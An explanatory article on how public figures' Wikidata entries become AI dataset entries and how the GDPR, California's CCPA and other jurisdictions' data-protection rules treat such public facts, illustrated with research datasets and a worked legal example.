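# Public figures in AI training datasets: identifiability and data-protection rules

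## How people in a knowledge base become entries in AI datasets

Many of the large datasets researchers use to train and test AI systems contain information about real people, such as a politician's date of birth, a singer's awards or an athlete's face. This information often comes from a knowledge base, a public, structured collection of facts about things and people (sometimes called a knowledge graph). The main one here is Wikidata. Volunteers edit it, and the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit behind Wikipedia, hosts it. Its contents carry a public-domain dedication, so copyright does not stop anyone from copying them for any purpose.

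In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of information about living people since 2018. Researchers, lawyers and regulators disagree about how much it requires of someone who copies facts about a film star from a public database into an entity dataset (one whose records describe particular named people or things). Much of that disagreement depends on what the dataset contains and how its makers built it.

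### How Wikidata stores a person

Everything Wikidata covers has its own page, called an item, and a permanent code beginning with Q, known as a Q-identifier. Q42 is Douglas Adams, who wrote *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, and Q5 is the concept "human". Each code is unique, so it distinguishes items that share a name, such as the two named "Elvis Presley", one for the singer and one for an album.

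What Wikidata records about an item takes the form of statements. A statement pairs a property, which is a type of fact with its own code beginning with P, with a value. Together with the item they make a triple, which Library Carpentry's *Reference*, a glossary for librarians, defines as a subject, a predicate and an object. Part of the entry for Adams looks like this:

| Subject | Property | Value |
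|---|---|---|
| Douglas Adams (Q42) | instance of (P31) | human (Q5) |
| Douglas Adams (Q42) | educated at (P69) | St John's College (Q691283) |
| Douglas Adams (Q42) | educated at (P69) | Brentwood School (Q4961791) |
| Douglas Adams (Q42) | date of birth (P569) | 11 March 1952 |
| Douglas Adams (Q42) | date of death (P570) | 11 May 2001 |

*Seeing and Knowing in the Wild* (2025), a paper on recognising things in photographs, formally defines Wikidata as a graph G = (E, R, T), where E is the set of items, R is the set of properties, and T, the set of triples, is a subset of E × R × E. Taken strictly, this definition leaves out Adams's date of birth, since a date is not an item. In practice, values can also be dates, numbers, text or image files. When the value is an item, the triple works as a link, so a reader can go from a person to a spouse or an employer, and from there to everyone else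 linked to the same item.

Statements can also carry qualifiers, which narrow them down, and references, which give a source. The documentation of qwikidata, a programming library for reading Wikidata, uses Adams's schooling as its example. The statement about St John's College has four qualifiers and two references, while the one about Brentwood School has two qualifiers and no references. Qualifiers matter a good deal for living people. *I have always found the whole area a minefield* (Baker and Mahal, 2024), a study of how Wikidata represents historical lives, cites the statement that Angela Merkel was a research fellow at an East Berlin chemistry institute from 1978 to 1990. A dataset maker who copies only the triple loses the dates, which show that she left the job decades ago.

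Wikidata entries also link to outside catalogues. Baker and Mahal describe Wikidata as a hub for other systems' identifiers, such as IMDb's for films and ISNI, a standard number for people. *Linking Speakers of the German Parliament to Wikidata* (2026) checked the entries of 4,325 parliamentary speakers. Dates of birth, occupations, parties and offices were almost complete, though only about 24% of the speakers had a statement on their education. Links to GND and VIAF, two catalogues that libraries use to tell authors apart, were also almost complete. Anyone with a person's Q-identifier can therefore often find that person in several other databases, even without the name.

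### How many people Wikidata covers

Wikidata probably has entries for around ten million people or more, though counts differ. In 2022 a query in UMBC's *Exploring Wikidata Through Queries*, a set of university course slides, returned 10,298,074 instances of "human", possibly with some duplicates. Baker and Mahal found the property "employer" on 1.9 million pages in 2023 and estimated that this was roughly 20% of all entries for people, which implies about 9.5 million. Kronk (2026), in *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, downloaded the human entries in August 2026 and got only 6,505,428. Wikidata is unlikely to have lost a third of its entries for people, so Kronk's download is probably incomplete. Every person in it has an English label, which suggests that the query left out people without one.

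Staufer (2025) writes in *What Should LLMs Forget?* that Wikidata contains "over 1.3 billion entities". Wikidata had about 123 million entries of all kinds in October 2026, so this figure cannot be a count of people or even of all entries. It is much closer to the number of statements in Wikidata, which was roughly 1.65 billion in early 2025.

Living people are harder to count because Wikidata has no separate class for them. The class "human" includes both the living and the dead (*A Multi-Axial Mindset for Ontology Design Lessons from Wikidata's Polyhierarchical Structure*, 2025). Anyone counting them has to infer that a person is alive from a missing date of death, which is weak evidence because Wikidata entries are often incomplete. In Kronk's data, 64% of people had no statement about their birthplace.

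### From entry to dataset

*When the Text Is Silent* (Wang and Song, 2026), an audit from November 2026, shows how a team turns these entries into a working dataset. The audit examined whether language models that label a text stick to what it contains or fill the gaps from memory. This required people the models would recognise and a record of facts to compare the answers with.

Wang and Song began with the 1,000 articles about people that had the most page views on English Wikipedia from October 2025 to October 2026, using Wikipedia's page types and Wikidata's classes to exclude other pages. They then removed five entries that the filter had missed: a duo, a generation label, a dynasty, a mythological figure and a legal doctrine. This left 995. Other teams start from Wikidata and keep every item with the triple "instance of: human", as Staufer did.

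The popularity filter determines whose data enter the dataset, and page views measure attention, not a person's role in public life. Someone can enter such a dataset because of a single period in the news. Wang and Song sorted their figures by whether the attention was sustained, intermittent or confined to a single month. Of the 995 figures, 382 came from film and television, 229 from sport, 147 from music and 123 from politics. Staufer used a score based on page views, article length and number of language editions to select 100 people with a high web presence and 100 with a low one.

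Wang and Song then retrieved each person's attributes from Wikidata and reduced them to four labels: occupation (16 categories), country of residence (six), age bracket (five) and gender (four). This reduction loses some detail. The models' answers agreed with the Wikidata labels more than 97% of the time on age and gender but only 87 to 88% of the time on country, and Wang and Song attributed the difference to people whose citizenship, birthplace and current home are in different countries. Staufer kept 243 properties, including "spouse", "blood type" and "convicted of", and left out those that Wikidata records for fewer than 100 people.

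The last step turns facts into test items for a model. A common method is to hide the value of a triple and ask for it, so that (Douglas Adams, educated at, St John's College) becomes a question about where Adams studied. Wang and Song instead wrote short texts about an ordinary person, gave that person a celebrity's name, and either contradicted or omitted the celebrity's real attributes. They also used the same texts with 3,906 control names, some invented and others one letter away from the celebrity's name. To avoid using notable people's names as controls, they discarded any name whose Wikidata entry linked to ten or more pages on Wikipedia or its sister projects. This filter still lets through the names of less prominent people, and Wang and Song acknowledge that an invented name may also belong to a private person.

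Each of three commercial models received 121,594 prompts. All three recognised at least 92% of the public figures, and in the main test none answered from memory when the text contradicted what it remembered. When the text contained no evidence, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the celebrity's real occupation 17.0 percentage points more often with the celebrity's name than with an invented one, and the celebrity's age bracket 14.9 points more often. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did neither. Of the 359 unsupported labels that GPT-5.6 Luna gave to the famous names, 98.6% matched Wikidata. Replacing the name with a placeholder eliminated the effect.

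The dataset was used to test what the models had already learned about 995 people, not to train them. This was possible only because the dataset held the same facts in a tidier form. In their ethics statement, Wang and Song write that all the biographical information came from public records and that they collected no personal data "from private individuals". That wording leaves open how to classify the data on the 995 people.

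### What such datasets are for

Some of these datasets are used to test models. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) uses 1,640 prominent people from a Wikipedia list of important articles, with their dates and places of birth and death taken from Wikidata. It tests how precisely models can answer, since a model with low confidence in the exact day may still give the correct year or century. Staufer tests for memorisation, a model's ability to reproduce a fact or text from its training data, by checking whether the model gives the true value of a fact a higher probability than any of 100 false ones. For LLaMA 3.1-8B, a mid-sized model, the average rate was 38.8% for the well-known people and 22.4% for the lesser-known.

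Other researchers try to change the facts stored in a model. In knowledge editing, or updating, they replace a fact in a trained model and then check what else has changed. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) turns each triple into a question and puts exactly the same question to the model before and after the edit. In unlearning, researchers try to remove certain facts altogether. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) uses 11 public subjects, including Beyoncé, Kanye West and Taylor Swift, and stores every triple with a link to its source. *PPU-Bench* (2026) takes 500 public figures from ranking lists and sorts the facts in their Wikipedia biographies into basic, sensitive and ordinary ones. It then uses a language model to write about 25,000 question-and-answer pairs, of which 12,167 passed the final filter. This research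 could help people get their data out of a model, but it requires a dataset of facts about people.

Researchers also use Wikipedia and Wikidata to build datasets of faces. For *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology* (2025), researchers listed 80 celebrities by hand, took the names of 2,755 athletes from Wikipedia's page on the 2020 Summer Olympics, and searched for photographs by name. *NAMESAKES* (2026) takes portraits from the Wikipedia pages of people with different levels of fame to test whether image generators have memorised their faces. For *IndicFairFace*, Mohsin, Khan and colleagues (2026) queried Wikidata for humans with Indian citizenship, a birthplace in a known state and a freely licensed picture. For states with too few pictures, they added results from web image searches for phrases such as "man face" with the state's name, so some of the faces may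 belong to people with no public role. The labels give only gender and state. The researchers used half of the images to train a method that removes regional cues from image models, and the other half to test it.

Public figures also end up in training data without anyone selecting them. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) searched CommonPool, a huge set of images and captions scraped from the web, for the names of about 48,000 celebrities who were alive when an earlier project listed them. It found 45,829 of the names.

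### What the GDPR covers

The GDPR applies to personal data, which it defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person (a human being, not a company), called the data subject. People are identifiable if someone can single them out, directly or indirectly, by means reasonably likely to be used, such as a name, identification number or online identifier. If a dataset maker replaces names with codes that further information can link back to people, the data are pseudonymised, and the GDPR still binds whoever can make the link. It stops applying only when the data are anonymous, meaning that nobody can identify a person from them by any means reasonably likely to be used.

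Under the GDPR, most duties fall on the controller, the person or body that decides why and how to process the data. For an entity dataset, this is usually a university or a company. The controller needs a legal basis, such as consent or legitimate interest. Legitimate interest allows processing without consent if the processing is necessary for that interest and the person's rights do not outweigh it. Facts from Wikidata are third-party data because the controller gets them from a source other than the person they describe, who may not know that the dataset exists. The GDPR does not define "public figure", a term for a person with a role in public life, and courts decide case by case who counts as one.

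Stricter rules protect special category data, which reveal such things as health, religion, political opinion, ethnicity or sexual orientation. Wikidata contains less of this data than one might expect, but Kronk still counted 78,065 people with a statement on ethnicity and 15,240 with one on sexual orientation, in a download that was probably incomplete. Three quarters of the people with a statement on sexual orientation were recorded as something other than heterosexual. Politicians' entries routinely include special category data. Nearly all the German parliamentary speakers have a party on their entry, which is a fair guide to their political opinions.

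Whether the GDPR applies also depends on where the dataset maker works. If a controller has an establishment in the EU, the GDPR covers processing in the context of that establishment's activities, regardless of where the computers are or the nationality of the people in the data. Staufer works at a university in Berlin, so the GDPR covers tests there on an American rapper. If a controller has no EU establishment, the GDPR applies only if the processing relates to offering goods or services to people in the EU or to monitoring their behaviour there. Wang and Song work in Evanston and Shenzhen, and looking up an actor's occupation for a test resembles neither activity. However, a European laboratory that downloaded their data and used it for its own purposes would be a controller in its own right.

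The GDPR does not cover dead people, though member states may make their own rules for them. Denmark, for example, extends protection to ten years after death. A large part of some datasets therefore falls outside the GDPR. Of the 1,640 people in the test of dates and places, 1,539 have a recorded date of death, so at most 101 can still be alive. At least 51% of the German speakers are dead. Lists based on current page views or current fame presumably include a much larger share of living people. The GDPR can still apply to part of a dead person's entry, because a triple that names their spouse or child is also information about that relative, who may well be alive.

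Conferences in the field use submission checklists to ask authors whether their data name or uniquely identify individual people. For a dataset keyed to names or Q-identifiers, the literal answer is yes, but people disagree about what should follow from that. One view is that public facts about notable people need little further protection because anyone can already look them up. Another is that the entries are personal data that a dataset maker may use without consent under certain conditions. The most restrictive view is that publishing a fact about someone does not give anyone permission to train an AI system on it.

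## The view that public facts about public figures need no further protection

The case for leaving public facts alone starts with their prior publication. If newspapers, film databases and Wikidata all give an actor's date of birth, a researcher who copies it into an entity dataset reveals nothing new. In 2024 a coalition of industry associations made a similar argument against a California privacy bill that would have treated scraped information differently. In a letter quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1008 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024), they wrote that information "in the public domain does not suddenly become nonpublic" because of how someone accesses it. They warned that the bill would interfere with research and public safety work and violate the right to receive and share information.

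Supporters of this view also argue that notable people expect scrutiny. An actor who gives interviews and attends premieres knows that strangers will learn her age and whom she married, and she earns her living partly from that attention. One more copy of those facts does her little harm. If a researcher removed her from a dataset of 995 celebrities, her birthday would still be listed on Wikidata and Wikipedia and in newspapers.

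Another argument is practical: factual tests of AI need real people, because a model cannot have learned anything about a newly invented person. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 14,672 facts from Wikidata, using at least two names for the subject of each fact. Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his alias, Jack Back. A test with made-up names could not have found this, because invented people have no aliases on the web. Like many dataset makers, the researchers note that the public figures in their data already appear in Wikimedia projects.

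### What California counts as publicly available

California has written much of this view into law. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), which took effect in 2020, lets residents see, correct and delete personal information that a business holds about them, and stop its sale. It defines personal information about as broadly as the GDPR defines personal data, to include anything that someone could reasonably link to a particular person or household. However, it then makes two large exclusions, which now stand in section 1798.140(v)(2) of the Civil Code. The text in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1008* (2024) excludes "publicly available information" and also "lawfully obtained, truthful information that is a matter of public concern". Information is publicly available if it fits any one of these descriptions:

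- Federal, state or local government records lawfully make it available.
- A business has a reasonable basis to believe that the person, or widely distributed media, lawfully made it available to the general public.
- The person disclosed it to someone without restricting it to a specific audience, and that someone made it available.

These descriptions apply regardless of fame, to a shop assistant in a local newspaper as well as a film star, so California does not have to decide who is a public figure. They also cover sensitive facts such as religion, ethnicity and sexual orientation, which normally get extra protection under the CCPA but lose both the extra and the ordinary protection once they are publicly available.

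The exclusion covers only information that became public lawfully, so a business cannot rely on a leak. It also does not cover biometric information that the business collected without the person's knowledge. The CCPA's definition of biometric information includes images of a face from which software can extract a faceprint, if someone uses or intends to use them to establish identity. A company that scrapes celebrity portraits to train a face recognition system therefore has a much weaker claim to the exclusion than one that copies celebrities' birthdays.

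The exclusion used to be narrower. In the original 2018 text, only government records could count as publicly available, and only if the business used them for a purpose compatible with the government's purpose in keeping them. In 2019 the California Legislature's *AB 874* deleted that condition. In 2020 voters extended the exclusion to information from the media and the person's own disclosures. *Senate Bill No. 435* (2025) would have narrowed it again by deleting the part that covers disclosures to other people and removing the words "reasonable basis to believe". A committee held the bill in August 2026.

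### What AB 1008 changed for AI systems

AB 1008, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2024, added a list of the formats in which personal information can exist. The list runs from vinyl records to "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". It took effect on 1 January 2025, according to EPIC's *California Legislative Session Roundup*. (EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, is a campaign group.)

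An earlier draft of the bill named the "model weights of artificial neural networks", the numbers that a model learns in training. The industry coalition objected that weights contain no personal data and that a company could not search them to answer a request for access or deletion. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the assembly member who introduced the bill, replied that models can recite long passages of their training data. She compared a language model to a compressed file, which a business could use to send personal information to a buyer. The final wording is based on what the system can output, which avoids the question of what weights contain.

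People disagreed about what the bill achieved. Mahoney (2024), in *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation*, advised California's privacy regulator that the bill only restated existing law, under which people could already ask to see, correct or delete their information in an AI system. CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, joined other industry groups in asking for a veto, arguing that the bill created uncertainty where there had been none. Francis, Do and Gray, in *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*, also found ambiguities in how the bill applies to language models.

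A provision that Bauer-Kahan agreed to drop would have mattered more for entity datasets. It would have excluded anything a business gathered from websites by "automated mass data extraction techniques" from the definition of publicly available information, and it prompted the coalition's remark about the public domain. Without it, AB 1008 does little for someone whose facts are already public. If an actor's published birth date is not personal information in a spreadsheet, it does not become personal information inside a model. The same reasoning does not cover a false birth date that the model makes up, since nobody published it and it is not truthful.

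### An actor's entry under the California test

Suppose a dataset row holds an actor's name, date of birth and spouse. The CCPA applies only if the actor lives in California and the holder is a business. The law defines a business as a for-profit organisation that operates in California and either has annual revenue above $25 million (adjusted for inflation), buys, sells or shares the personal information of at least 100,000 people or households a year, or earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing such information. A large AI company meets this definition, but a non-profit university does not and so has no CCPA duties for the same row. An actor who lives in Paris has no CCPA rights over such a row.

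If the holder is an AI company and the actor lives in Los Angeles, the actor's name is clearly publicly available under the CCPA, because film credits and reviews are widely distributed media. The date of birth is publicly available if the actor has given it in an interview or a newspaper has lawfully printed it. A Wikidata statement that cites the newspaper gives the company a reasonable basis for believing that the date is publicly available. A statement without a reference gives a weaker basis, and the CCPA does not define "widely distributed media", so it is uncertain whether Wikidata alone would be enough.

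The identity of a public figure's spouse is harder to classify. Many marriages are in open government records, and celebrity weddings are often in the news. But California offers confidential marriage licences, whose records the public cannot inspect. If a couple with such a licence has told only a few friends in confidence, their marriage is probably still personal information. It is also information about the spouse, who may have no public role, although the same test applies to both.

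Whether the exclusion applies also depends on how the company learned of the marriage. *Opinion No. 20-303* (Bonta and Lee, 2022), a formal opinion from California's attorney general, gives "married" as an example of an inference, a characteristic that a business deduces from other information. It concludes that a business must disclose an inference to the person if the business drew it from the kinds of information the CCPA lists and used it to create a profile, for instance to predict the person's behaviour. This applies even if the inference came from public records that the business would not have to disclose. A company can therefore use the exclusion if it copies the spouse's name from a news report, but not if it infers from property records that the actor is probably married and adds this to a profile.

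All three facts are usually publicly available. The actor then has no right under the CCPA to see them, delete them or stop their sale, and the company needs no reason to keep them.

### Why the First Amendment favours this view

The First Amendment limits American lawmakers' freedom to choose a stricter rule, because it protects the publication of true information. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), the Supreme Court overturned damages against a newspaper that had printed a rape victim's name from a police report. It held that a state may punish the publication of lawfully obtained, truthful information on a matter of public significance only to serve an interest of the highest order. California's exclusion for matters of public concern uses very similar words. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Court extended this reasoning to commercial data when it struck down Vermont's limits on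 selling and using records of what doctors prescribed.

The closest precedent for an entity dataset is *IMDb.com, Inc. v. Becerra* (2020), a case about publishing actors' ages. In 2016, at the request of the Screen Actors Guild, California passed a law to reduce age discrimination in casting. If a subscriber to IMDb's paid service asked, the company had to remove their age from both their paid profile and its free public website. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the law down. Because the law banned particular content, the court applied strict scrutiny, under which a restriction survives only if it serves a compelling interest, is narrowly tailored and is the least restrictive way to serve that interest.

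The Ninth Circuit accepted that reducing age discrimination was a compelling interest, but it found that the state had not considered less restrictive measures and that the law left other sources of actors' ages untouched. The court also refused to give weaker protection to facts about private matters. IMDb had more than six million entries for cast and crew, and the court compared it to Wikipedia because users supplied much of the information. The reasoning would therefore probably protect a public database like Wikidata too.

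The ruling might even weaken the CCPA. A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *California’s Effort to Suppress the Publication of Age Information Violates the Constitution* (2020), suggests that companies may be able to refuse some requests to delete truthful published data because deletion would curtail their speech. That argument is strongest for someone who publishes a dataset. It less clearly protects a company that trains a model on a dataset it keeps private, since the company publishes nothing at that point.

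Courts are also divided on whether danger to a person can justify a restriction. After a lawyer killed a judge's son and shot her husband at their home, New Jersey passed Daniel's Law, which lets judges, prosecutors and police officers demand that businesses stop disclosing their home addresses and unpublished phone numbers. The free-speech group FIRE stresses in *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform, LLC*, its account of the main lawsuit, that the ban applies even when the address remains in public records. A federal court in New Jersey upheld the law in April 2026 as applied to fundraising organisations, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Jersey Daniel’s Law Ruled Constitutional in Free Speech Suit* (2026). A higher court, the Third Circuit, is considering whether the law is constitutional.

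In October 2026 another appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, struck down West Virginia's version. Smalley (2026), in *Court strikes down West Virginia law barring disclosure of public officials’ personal data*, reports that the judges found the law restricted speech based on its subject and made data brokers liable in too many circumstances. For example, it let officials sue a business without warning it first. The judges called the law notably different from similar laws in more than a dozen other states, so their ruling may not determine whether New Jersey's law stands.

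### Public data in Singapore, India and Canada

Other countries also exempt public information, but on narrower terms. California's exclusion is unusual because it both covers facts from almost any lawful public source and exempts them from the law entirely.

| Place | Which public facts qualify | What the exemption removes |
|---|---|---|
| California | Facts from government records, the person, widely distributed media or unrestricted disclosures | All CCPA rights and duties |
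| Singapore | Facts generally available to the public | The need for consent |
| India | Facts that the person made public, or that someone had a legal duty to make public | The whole data-protection act |
| Canada (federal) | Facts in a fixed list of sources | The need for knowledge and consent |

Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act recognises nearly as many sources of public data as California does, including what anyone could observe at a public event. Under the regulator's guidelines, an organisation may keep using data that were public when it collected them, even if they are no longer public. But such data are exempt only from the consent requirement. The organisation must still have a purpose that a reasonable person would consider appropriate and keep the data secure.

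Under India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, whether a public fact is exempt depends on who published it. The Act exempts a birthday that an actor posts on social media herself, but not one that a journalist finds out and prints, unless a law required the publication. A separate exemption, for research that meets government standards and leads to no decisions about particular individuals, may be more useful to dataset makers. Under rules issued in November 2025, most of the Act's duties begin eighteen months later.

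Canada's federal list of publicly available information covers telephone directories, professional directories, public registries, court records, and publications such as magazines, books and newspapers. Any use of information from professional directories, registries or court records must relate directly to the purpose for which it appears there. Information in a publication qualifies only if the person provided it, so an actor's interview qualifies but gossip about her marriage does not. In 2021 Canadian privacy commissioners rejected the argument of Clearview AI, a face recognition company, that photographs it had scraped from the web were publicly available in this sense. But free expression is also a constraint in Canada. In 2025, in a case Clearview brought, an Alberta court found the province's similar definition unconstitutionally narrow.

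The Indian and Canadian tests are hard to apply to Wikidata. A triple records an actor's date of birth but not whether she disclosed it herself, and the reference that might show this is often missing.

### What an open licence does not cover

Dataset makers often mention CC0, the public-domain dedication on Wikidata's contents. It is a waiver, and people can waive only their own rights. A volunteer who adds an actor's birth date to Wikidata gives up any copyright she has in the entry, but she has no authority to give up the actor's rights. Creative Commons, which wrote CC0, states in its summary that the tool does not affect other people's privacy or publicity rights (publicity rights let people control the commercial use of their name or face).

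In *A curated global dataset of open science initiatives and policies*, Maddi, Simard and Dorsch (2026) released their data under CC BY, which allows reuse with attribution, but they say the licence does not override data-protection obligations where professional contacts are identifiable.

Copyright law can also restrict material that privacy law does not, and the reverse. A magazine may own the copyright in a profile of an actor even though California privacy law lets a business use the facts in it freely. Because CC0 deals only with copyright, the argument that public facts need no further protection has to rest on the facts having been published.

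### When public facts add up

The fact that information is already public is a good argument against protecting a single fact further, but a weaker one when someone gathers many facts about the same person. Bonta and Lee cite research in which a person's date and place of birth, combined with public databases, helped to predict their social security number, which Americans use to prove their identity to banks and employers. Date and place of birth are standard Wikidata properties. The United States has assigned the numbers at random since 2011, but most living public figures got theirs earlier.

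In 1989 the US Supreme Court held that the FBI could withhold its compiled record of a man's criminal history from journalists, even though much of the information was already public in courthouses and police stations around the country. The Court reasoned that searching scattered files is very different from consulting a single summary. The ruling shows that even American law can treat a collection as more private than its parts, but it concerned what the government must release, so it does not allow a state to punish people who compile public facts.

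Supporters of the public-facts view can reasonably reply that Wikidata has already gathered the facts. A dataset with only a few broad labels for an actor, like Wang and Song's, contains less information about her than her Wikidata entry does, and it is hard to see what harm the copy adds. The reply fails when a dataset maker adds something, for example by using Q-identifiers to join Wikidata to other databases, attaching photographs or inferring new attributes. It also fails when Wikidata later changes. If its volunteers delete a private address or correct a false statement about a marriage, the old version stays in every copy already downloaded.

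## The view that a named entry is personal data but can be used without consent

Unlike California law, the GDPR treats an actor's date of birth as personal data even if newspapers have published it widely, so anyone who copies it into an entity dataset takes on a controller's duties. But consent is only one of six legal bases in the GDPR, and a dataset maker who meets the conditions of another can use the data without asking the actor. People who hold this view accept that her entry deserves protection, and think the law provides it by requiring the dataset maker to have a good enough reason, take no more than necessary and give her interests proper weight.

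### Published facts are still personal data

The Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say on what counts as personal data, and it has repeatedly refused to exempt public information. Three of its main rulings concerned the GDPR's predecessor, a 1995 directive that defined personal data in nearly the same words.

In *Lindqvist* (2003), a church worker in Sweden made web pages about 18 colleagues, describing their jobs and hobbies and sometimes giving their phone numbers. She also mentioned that one of them had injured her foot and was working half-time. The Court held that naming people on a web page counts as processing personal data and that the foot injury was health data. The exemption for purely private activities did not apply, because anyone on the internet could read the pages.

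*Satamedia* (2008) involved something closer to an entity dataset. A company had copied the incomes of about 1.2 million people from Finland's public tax records and printed the figures in a newspaper, and a sister company sent them to customers by text message. The Court held that the directive applied even to files containing only what the media had already published. It reasoned that otherwise a state could remove people's protection by publishing their data.

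*Google Spain* (2014) began when a man complained that a search for his name led to old newspaper notices about the forced sale of his property. Although the newspaper had published the notices lawfully, the Court held that Google was a controller in its own right, partly because a search on a name produces a structured overview of a person that would otherwise be hard to assemble. It added that a person's role in public life can justify keeping such results. Data-protection law therefore still covers public figures, though their fame affects how much protection they get.

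Information about a person is still personal data when it concerns their professional role. According to the Icelandic Data Protection Authority's *Disclosure of information about individuals acting on behalf of legal entities* (2025), someone had asked the Czech health ministry who signed its contracts for COVID tests. The request led to *Mgr. L. H. v Ministerstvo zdravotnictví* (case C-710/23, 2025), in which the Court of Justice of the EU held that the names, signatures and contact details of people who act for a company are personal data. A Wikidata statement that someone is the chief executive of a bank is therefore information about that person as well as about the bank.

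Data-protection rules apply even to personal details in an official register. Nešpor (2025) describes a case in which a company's founding contract appeared in the commercial register with a partner's home address and identity card number. In 2024 the Court held that the agency running the register could not refuse every request to delete details that the law did not require it to publish.

### Why consent is rarely the basis

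In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities, adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). Web scraping is the use of automated tools to copy data from websites. The guidelines cover private bodies that collect training data from public sources, including open-data portals, and developers who reuse a dataset that someone else has scraped. The law firm Sidley's summary, *What Do the European Data Protection Board’s Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026), stresses the point about reuse for anyone buying such data.

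The Board writes that consent would "most probably not" be an applicable legal basis for this kind of collection. A company that scrapes third-party data has no direct relationship with the people concerned and usually cannot identify and ask them all. The Board also rejects treating publication as consent. People may not know their data are online, and even those who posted the data themselves have not thereby agreed to scraping for a particular purpose.

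This reasoning fits a crawl of millions of web pages better than a list of 1,000 celebrities. The maker of an entity dataset knows who is in it, and most film stars can be contacted through an agent. Consent is still a poor basis for such a dataset. Under the GDPR, it must be freely given, specific and informed. Silence does not count as consent, so the maker would have to remove everyone who ignored the request. Anyone who agreed could withdraw later, and repeated removals would make a test set hard to use for comparing models over time.

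Requiring consent would also skew the sample. People who agree to appear in an AI dataset probably differ from those who refuse, and people with little web presence are the hardest to reach. Staufer's comparison of well-known and lesser-known people needed both groups.

### The three conditions of legitimate interest

The Board expects private bodies to rely mostly on legitimate interest, which a controller can use only if it meets three conditions.

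The interest must be lawful, clearly stated, and real rather than speculative. It can be commercial. In 2024 the Court of Justice accepted that a Dutch tennis association's interest in selling members' data to sponsors could be legitimate, provided it was lawful. The EDPB says that interests such as developing a conversational assistant or detecting fraud may qualify. For a general-purpose model whose eventual uses are unknown, it recommends stating why the model is being developed, such as for commercial or scientific purposes.

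Processing is necessary if it actually serves the interest and no less intrusive method would be equally effective. The Board suggests considering narrower collection criteria, pseudonymised data or synthetic data (artificial records that describe nobody) as alternatives.

The last condition is the balancing test, which the controller fails if the interests or rights of the people in the data override its own. The Board lists several things to weigh:

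- how private the facts are
- how many people the data cover, and how indiscriminately the controller collected them
- what could happen to those people as a result
- whether they could reasonably expect this use

Expectations depend on the source website, any limits it places on scraping, and whether people published the facts themselves. They also depend on who the people are. The Board lists being a "public figure" as one characteristic to consider, but does not define the term or give it a fixed weight.

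A controller that fails the balancing test can add safeguards and repeat the test. The Board does not count measures that the GDPR already requires, such as keeping the data secure. But letting people opt out before collection, without having to give a reason, could change the result.

### A test set of 1,000 living people

Suppose a software company in Dublin wants to know how often its language model gets facts about real people wrong. It takes 1,000 living actors, athletes and musicians from Wikidata and records five properties for each: occupation, date of birth, citizenship, place of education and awards. That makes 5,000 facts if every entry is complete. The Board's draft concerns training data, but the three conditions come from the GDPR and also apply to test data.

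The company can easily defend an interest in measuring a model's errors about people. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and the Board wants developers to reduce the risk that a model will produce false information about people, which they can hardly do without measuring errors. Describing the interest as "future AI research" would be weaker, since that could cover almost anything.

Necessity is harder to show. The company could not test factual recall with synthetic people or with names replaced by codes. But dead actors, whom the GDPR does not protect, may serve just as well if the company only wants to know whether its model can recall a birth date. It needs living actors to measure errors that could harm someone, or to check facts that still change, such as awards.

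The company also has to justify the number of people in its sample. If the model gets 40% of the birth dates wrong in a random sample of 1,000 people, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. With 100 people it would be about 10 points, which might hide a real difference between two versions of the model. A sample of 1,000 is therefore defensible, but 100,000 would be harder to justify for this purpose. The company should also keep only the year of birth if it does not intend to test the day.

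The company probably passes the balancing test. The five facts are fairly harmless, though a full date of birth can help a fraudster. The collection is small and targeted. The people chosen have public careers, and many will have talked about their education and awards in interviews. The company uses the data only for testing, so the model does not learn anything new about them.

The company's case is weakest on whether the people named would expect this use of their data. As a rule of thumb, the Board says that people can more readily expect others to reuse data they made public themselves, but volunteers, rather than the people described, write Wikidata entries. The Board also suggests leaving out data from freely accessible sites if people cannot reasonably be expected to know that the data are there. A film star can guess that she has a Wikidata entry, but a footballer who played two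 seasons in a minor league may not know that he has one. The company would therefore have a stronger case if it chose people with sustained public careers.

The EDPB recommends using official, well-maintained sources rather than secondary ones, and recording when the controller collected each item. The company could apply this to Wikidata by keeping only statements with a good reference and storing the download date with each one. It could also restrict access to the file and delete it when the tests end.

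The result is less certain if the company trains a model on the same 5,000 facts. The Board points out that personal data is hard to delete from a trained model. It recommends measures against memorisation, but a company that trains on facts about actors usually wants the model to memorise those facts. In one of the Board's examples, a text generator may generally pass the balancing test if its developer uses only freely accessible content that people have manifestly made public themselves and adds a range of safeguards. Facts that Wikidata volunteers took from newspapers do not fit that example.

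### Adding health and family facts

If the company also adds properties for medical condition, spouse and child to each entry, legitimate interest alone no longer covers the dataset, because health information is special category data. The GDPR prohibits processing such data unless one of a few exceptions applies, and legitimate interest is not among them.

The Board offers some relief to scrapers who collect sensitive data by accident. In *GC and Others* (2019), the Court of Justice held that the prohibition applies to a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The Board thinks similar reasoning could cover AI developers if they collect such data only incidentally, cannot reliably detect them beforehand, and take steps to remove them and keep them out of the model's answers. The Dublin company cannot use this argument because it chose to collect the property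 "medical condition" and could avoid doing so by leaving out one column.

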